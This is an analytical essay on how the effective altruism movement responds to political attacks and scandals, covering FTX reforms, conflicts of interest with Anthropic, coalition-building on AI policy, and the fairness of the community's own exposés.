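Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, sees the scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat. He told Agence France-Presse that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it could explain them better, eNCA reported. This makes sense for a movement that few people know much about, especially as most Americans who heard a short description of it in 2025 reacted positively.

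Olvera similarly lists work that the attacks leave out. Effective altruists' money supported early campaigns to build more housing, sewage testing to detect new diseases, and bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides. Olvera says such bans cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%, though Sri Lanka began them long before the movement existed. These projects are a good answer to the charge that the altruism is fake, but they don't address whether the movement is right about AI.

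Openness also gives critics claims to check. Robinson said that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. That was still true of the movement as a whole in 2025. But Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, gave the two causes about equal amounts that year, and its AI safety funding has since grown much faster. Robinson's claim may have been out of date when he made it, and a hostile reporter could use it to accuse him of misleading people.

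In 2025 Robinson was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which in theory can exercise significant control over the company. An opponent would certainly raise this tie. The role was public, and people who fear AI may well want someone like him in it. But readers should know about it when he talks about the movement and AI, and the article in which he did so didn't mention it.

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argues that effective altruism should be more ambitious about AI. He disagrees both with people who think the movement will fade away and with those who want it to concentrate on global health and animals. He proposes that it help the world handle the arrival of AGI by working on neglected problems, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. Concentration of power worries people on the left and the right, but AI welfare is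 much harder to defend in public, because the memo that circulated in the White House mocked concern for machine minds and Good Ventures had already stopped funding work on AI consciousness.

### Fighting back

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, is an effective altruist, a conservative and a member of Humans First. In March 2026, after Sacks attacked Humans First, Miller urged effective altruists to fight back harder against officials who smeared them. In September, in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, he complained that everyone was carrying on as if nothing unusual had happened. He thought the administration's campaign was "far worse than any previous scandal or crisis", including FTX, because senior officials and many influencers were now attacking the movement directly.

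Miller was right that the September campaign was new, but whether it was worse depends on how he measures the damage. FTX's collapse cost the movement far more money, since no major donor is known to have left because of the campaign. Miller also wrote that tens of thousands of pro-Trump influencers were taking part, a number nobody seems to have verified.

Singer published the best-known reply in October. He contrasted the lives saved by effective altruists' donations with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, and described the attacks as made in bad faith. His article probably pleased people who already agreed with him, but it also introduced new readers to the Pentagon's slogan and the memo's line about shrimp by repeating them. Singer made it easier to dismiss the movement as left-wing politics by bringing up President Trump's approval rating and tax cuts for the wealthy.

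Singer also said that effective altruists had inspired the leaders of AI companies to call for slower development. He was right to say so if it is true, but the memo had made much the same claim as an accusation, and Dario Amodei has spent years keeping his distance from the movement.

Publishing evidence has worked better than rhetoric. When nonprofits made OpenAI's subpoenas public, the company had to defend its requests in detail, and one of its senior employees criticised it. Tyler Johnston's investigation of a news site with apparently fake reporters prompted Leading the Future to say that a vendor had used the site and that it had stopped working with that vendor. In both cases, outsiders could check at least some of the evidence.

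One person who replied to Miller in March thought the best defenders would be fair-minded outsiders who know the movement well enough to recognise a false charge. They are more believable because they have less to gain. But the movement can't produce them in an emergency, so it has to earn their respect beforehand.

### What changed after the scandals?

The clearest reform after FTX was splitting up Effective Ventures. It had housed several of the movement's best-known organisations, so a legal claim against it threatened all of them. It announced the split in December 2023, and Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism have since become independent. The split limits how far one organisation's troubles can spread, but it doesn't stop the same small circle from filling the important posts. Besides Robinson, Anthropic's trustees in 2025 were a former managing director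 of GiveWell and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long funded.

The leaders of effective altruism were slower to account for their own judgement. MacAskill discussed FTX at length on two podcasts in spring 2024, nearly a year and a half after the collapse, and set out what he had learned in *Personal reflections on FTX*. One member drafted a call for more reflection in November 2022 but published it, anonymously, only after Bankman-Fried's sentencing. A reader of *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* was still asking what leaders had known about Bankman-Fried and when, and couldn't remember ever getting a clear answer.

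It is hard to tell whether the movement now handles misconduct better, because little public evidence has appeared since the press reports of 2023 on how a woman who complained about a senior figure would be treated. It would help if the centre published yearly figures on how many complaints it received, how long it took over them and how often it acted, preferably checked by an outside body.

Conflicts of interest over Anthropic are an even bigger test. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement now has to show that its advice about AI is untainted, because the movement's allies hold so much wealth in the company. The commenter suggested a firewall between donors with Anthropic money and the people who choose grants. It would be easy to verify whether an organisation has such a rule in writing. Organisations still have time to write one before Anthropic employees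 can give away most of their shares.

Jacobin reported that Manifund caused considerable uproar in November 2026 by hiring Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff. Ellison had pleaded guilty, testified against Bankman-Fried and gone to prison, and people who believe in second chances can reasonably defend the decision. But Manifund raises money for other people's projects, and it could surely have found an administrator with no connection to FTX. The uproar suggests that many members of the movement care how such a hire looks, but the movement has no leader, so nobody in it could have prevented the hire.

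### Allies with no ties to effective altruism

A broad coalition makes guilt by association much harder, because critics can't attribute all of its members' opinions to a grant from Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047 a year earlier.

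The main danger is that the allies will look like a front. In May 2026, after Humans First had become a purely conservative group, the Washington Examiner was still writing about its "odd origins" among effective altruists, which the group had been slow to disclose.

Critics also suspect that effective altruists tell each audience what it wants to hear. *The past and future of AI safety* complains that they had begun reframing their case for slowing AI to suit Washington. All campaigners choose the arguments that matter most to their listeners, and an actor and a friar may support the same bill for different reasons. Tailoring an argument becomes dishonest when the speaker doesn't believe it or would deny it to another audience. Effective altruists get less benefit of the doubt than most campaigners because some of their best-known writers once discussed keeping quiet about AI in public.

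A coalition also changes what its members ask for. Unions and parents may care more about jobs and chatbots than about extinction, and could settle for a law that doesn't address it. Effective altruists may also have to give up the lead, which Williams thinks humanists should take. According to Nolan and Forlini, some people worry that the attacks on effective altruism could undo the political agreement starting to form on AI rules. If that worry is right, the coalition would be safer not depending on effective altruists.

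### Is the community fair to its own critics?

Effective altruists and rationalists disagree about whether they treat other people as they want journalists to treat them. Much of the argument concerns Lightcone's 2023 exposé of Nonlinear. Lightcone's staff spent nearly 1,000 hours on it. Two hours before publication, a longtime member of the community sent them message records that contradicted one of the claims, but they published on schedule. They later paid their two main sources $5,000 each.

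A sympathetic outsider argued afterwards that the community would have called the article a hit piece if a newspaper had published it. Miller had made a similar point when it came out, urging people to follow the standards of professional journalism. Lightcone replied that Nonlinear's founders had threatened to sue unless it waited another week, which it regarded as intimidation. That is a fair reason not to give in to the threat, but the founders had asked for the extra week before making any threats.

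People also disagreed about quoting the Amodei wedding page. Some called it a low blow. Others answered that Daniela Amodei had chosen to talk to a reporter about effective altruism, so it was reasonable to compare what she said with what she had written earlier. A recruiter for effective altruist organisations reported that several candidates had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want people on the forum scrutinising their personal lives. If this scrutiny drives away cautious people, the movement may end up with leaders who don't mind conflict.

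Other members think the community is too gentle with its friends. The reader who had complained about Scott Alexander remembered people answering that they knew him and he was a nice guy. Another member replied that the complaint was full of factual errors. That may be right, but people should have told the reader so at the time, because Alexander being nice to his friends doesn't answer a question about his views.

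### Practices that hold up under the four questions

The easiest defence is to disclose a tie before anyone asks. Since September 2017, GiveWell (2017) has had a page explaining its shared history with what is now Coefficient Giving. According to the page, the two have separate governing bodies, and support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures for GiveWell's operations can't exceed 20% of its operating expenses. Because the relationship is already public, critics can't expose it and have to argue about whether it matters. The cap doesn't cover money that passes through GiveWell to charities, so a fuller page would also give the two funders' share of that money.

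A good way to answer a true accusation is to admit the fact and explain what follows from it. An Anthropic executive could say, "I was involved for years, I still agree with parts of it, and here are the decisions I stay out of because of my family." That would answer the first two questions, truth and relevance, and leave little to discover later.

Publishing methods and data also helps, because readers then don't have to trust the researcher. If a company's secrets make this impossible, a safety group can invite someone who disagrees with the group to review the work and publish a separate opinion.

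The same standards apply when the community makes the accusations. Before publishing, an investigator can send the accused every specific claim, give them a fixed time to reply, and correct any errors. Lightcone, which had worked for six months, would have needed to wait one more week to do this.
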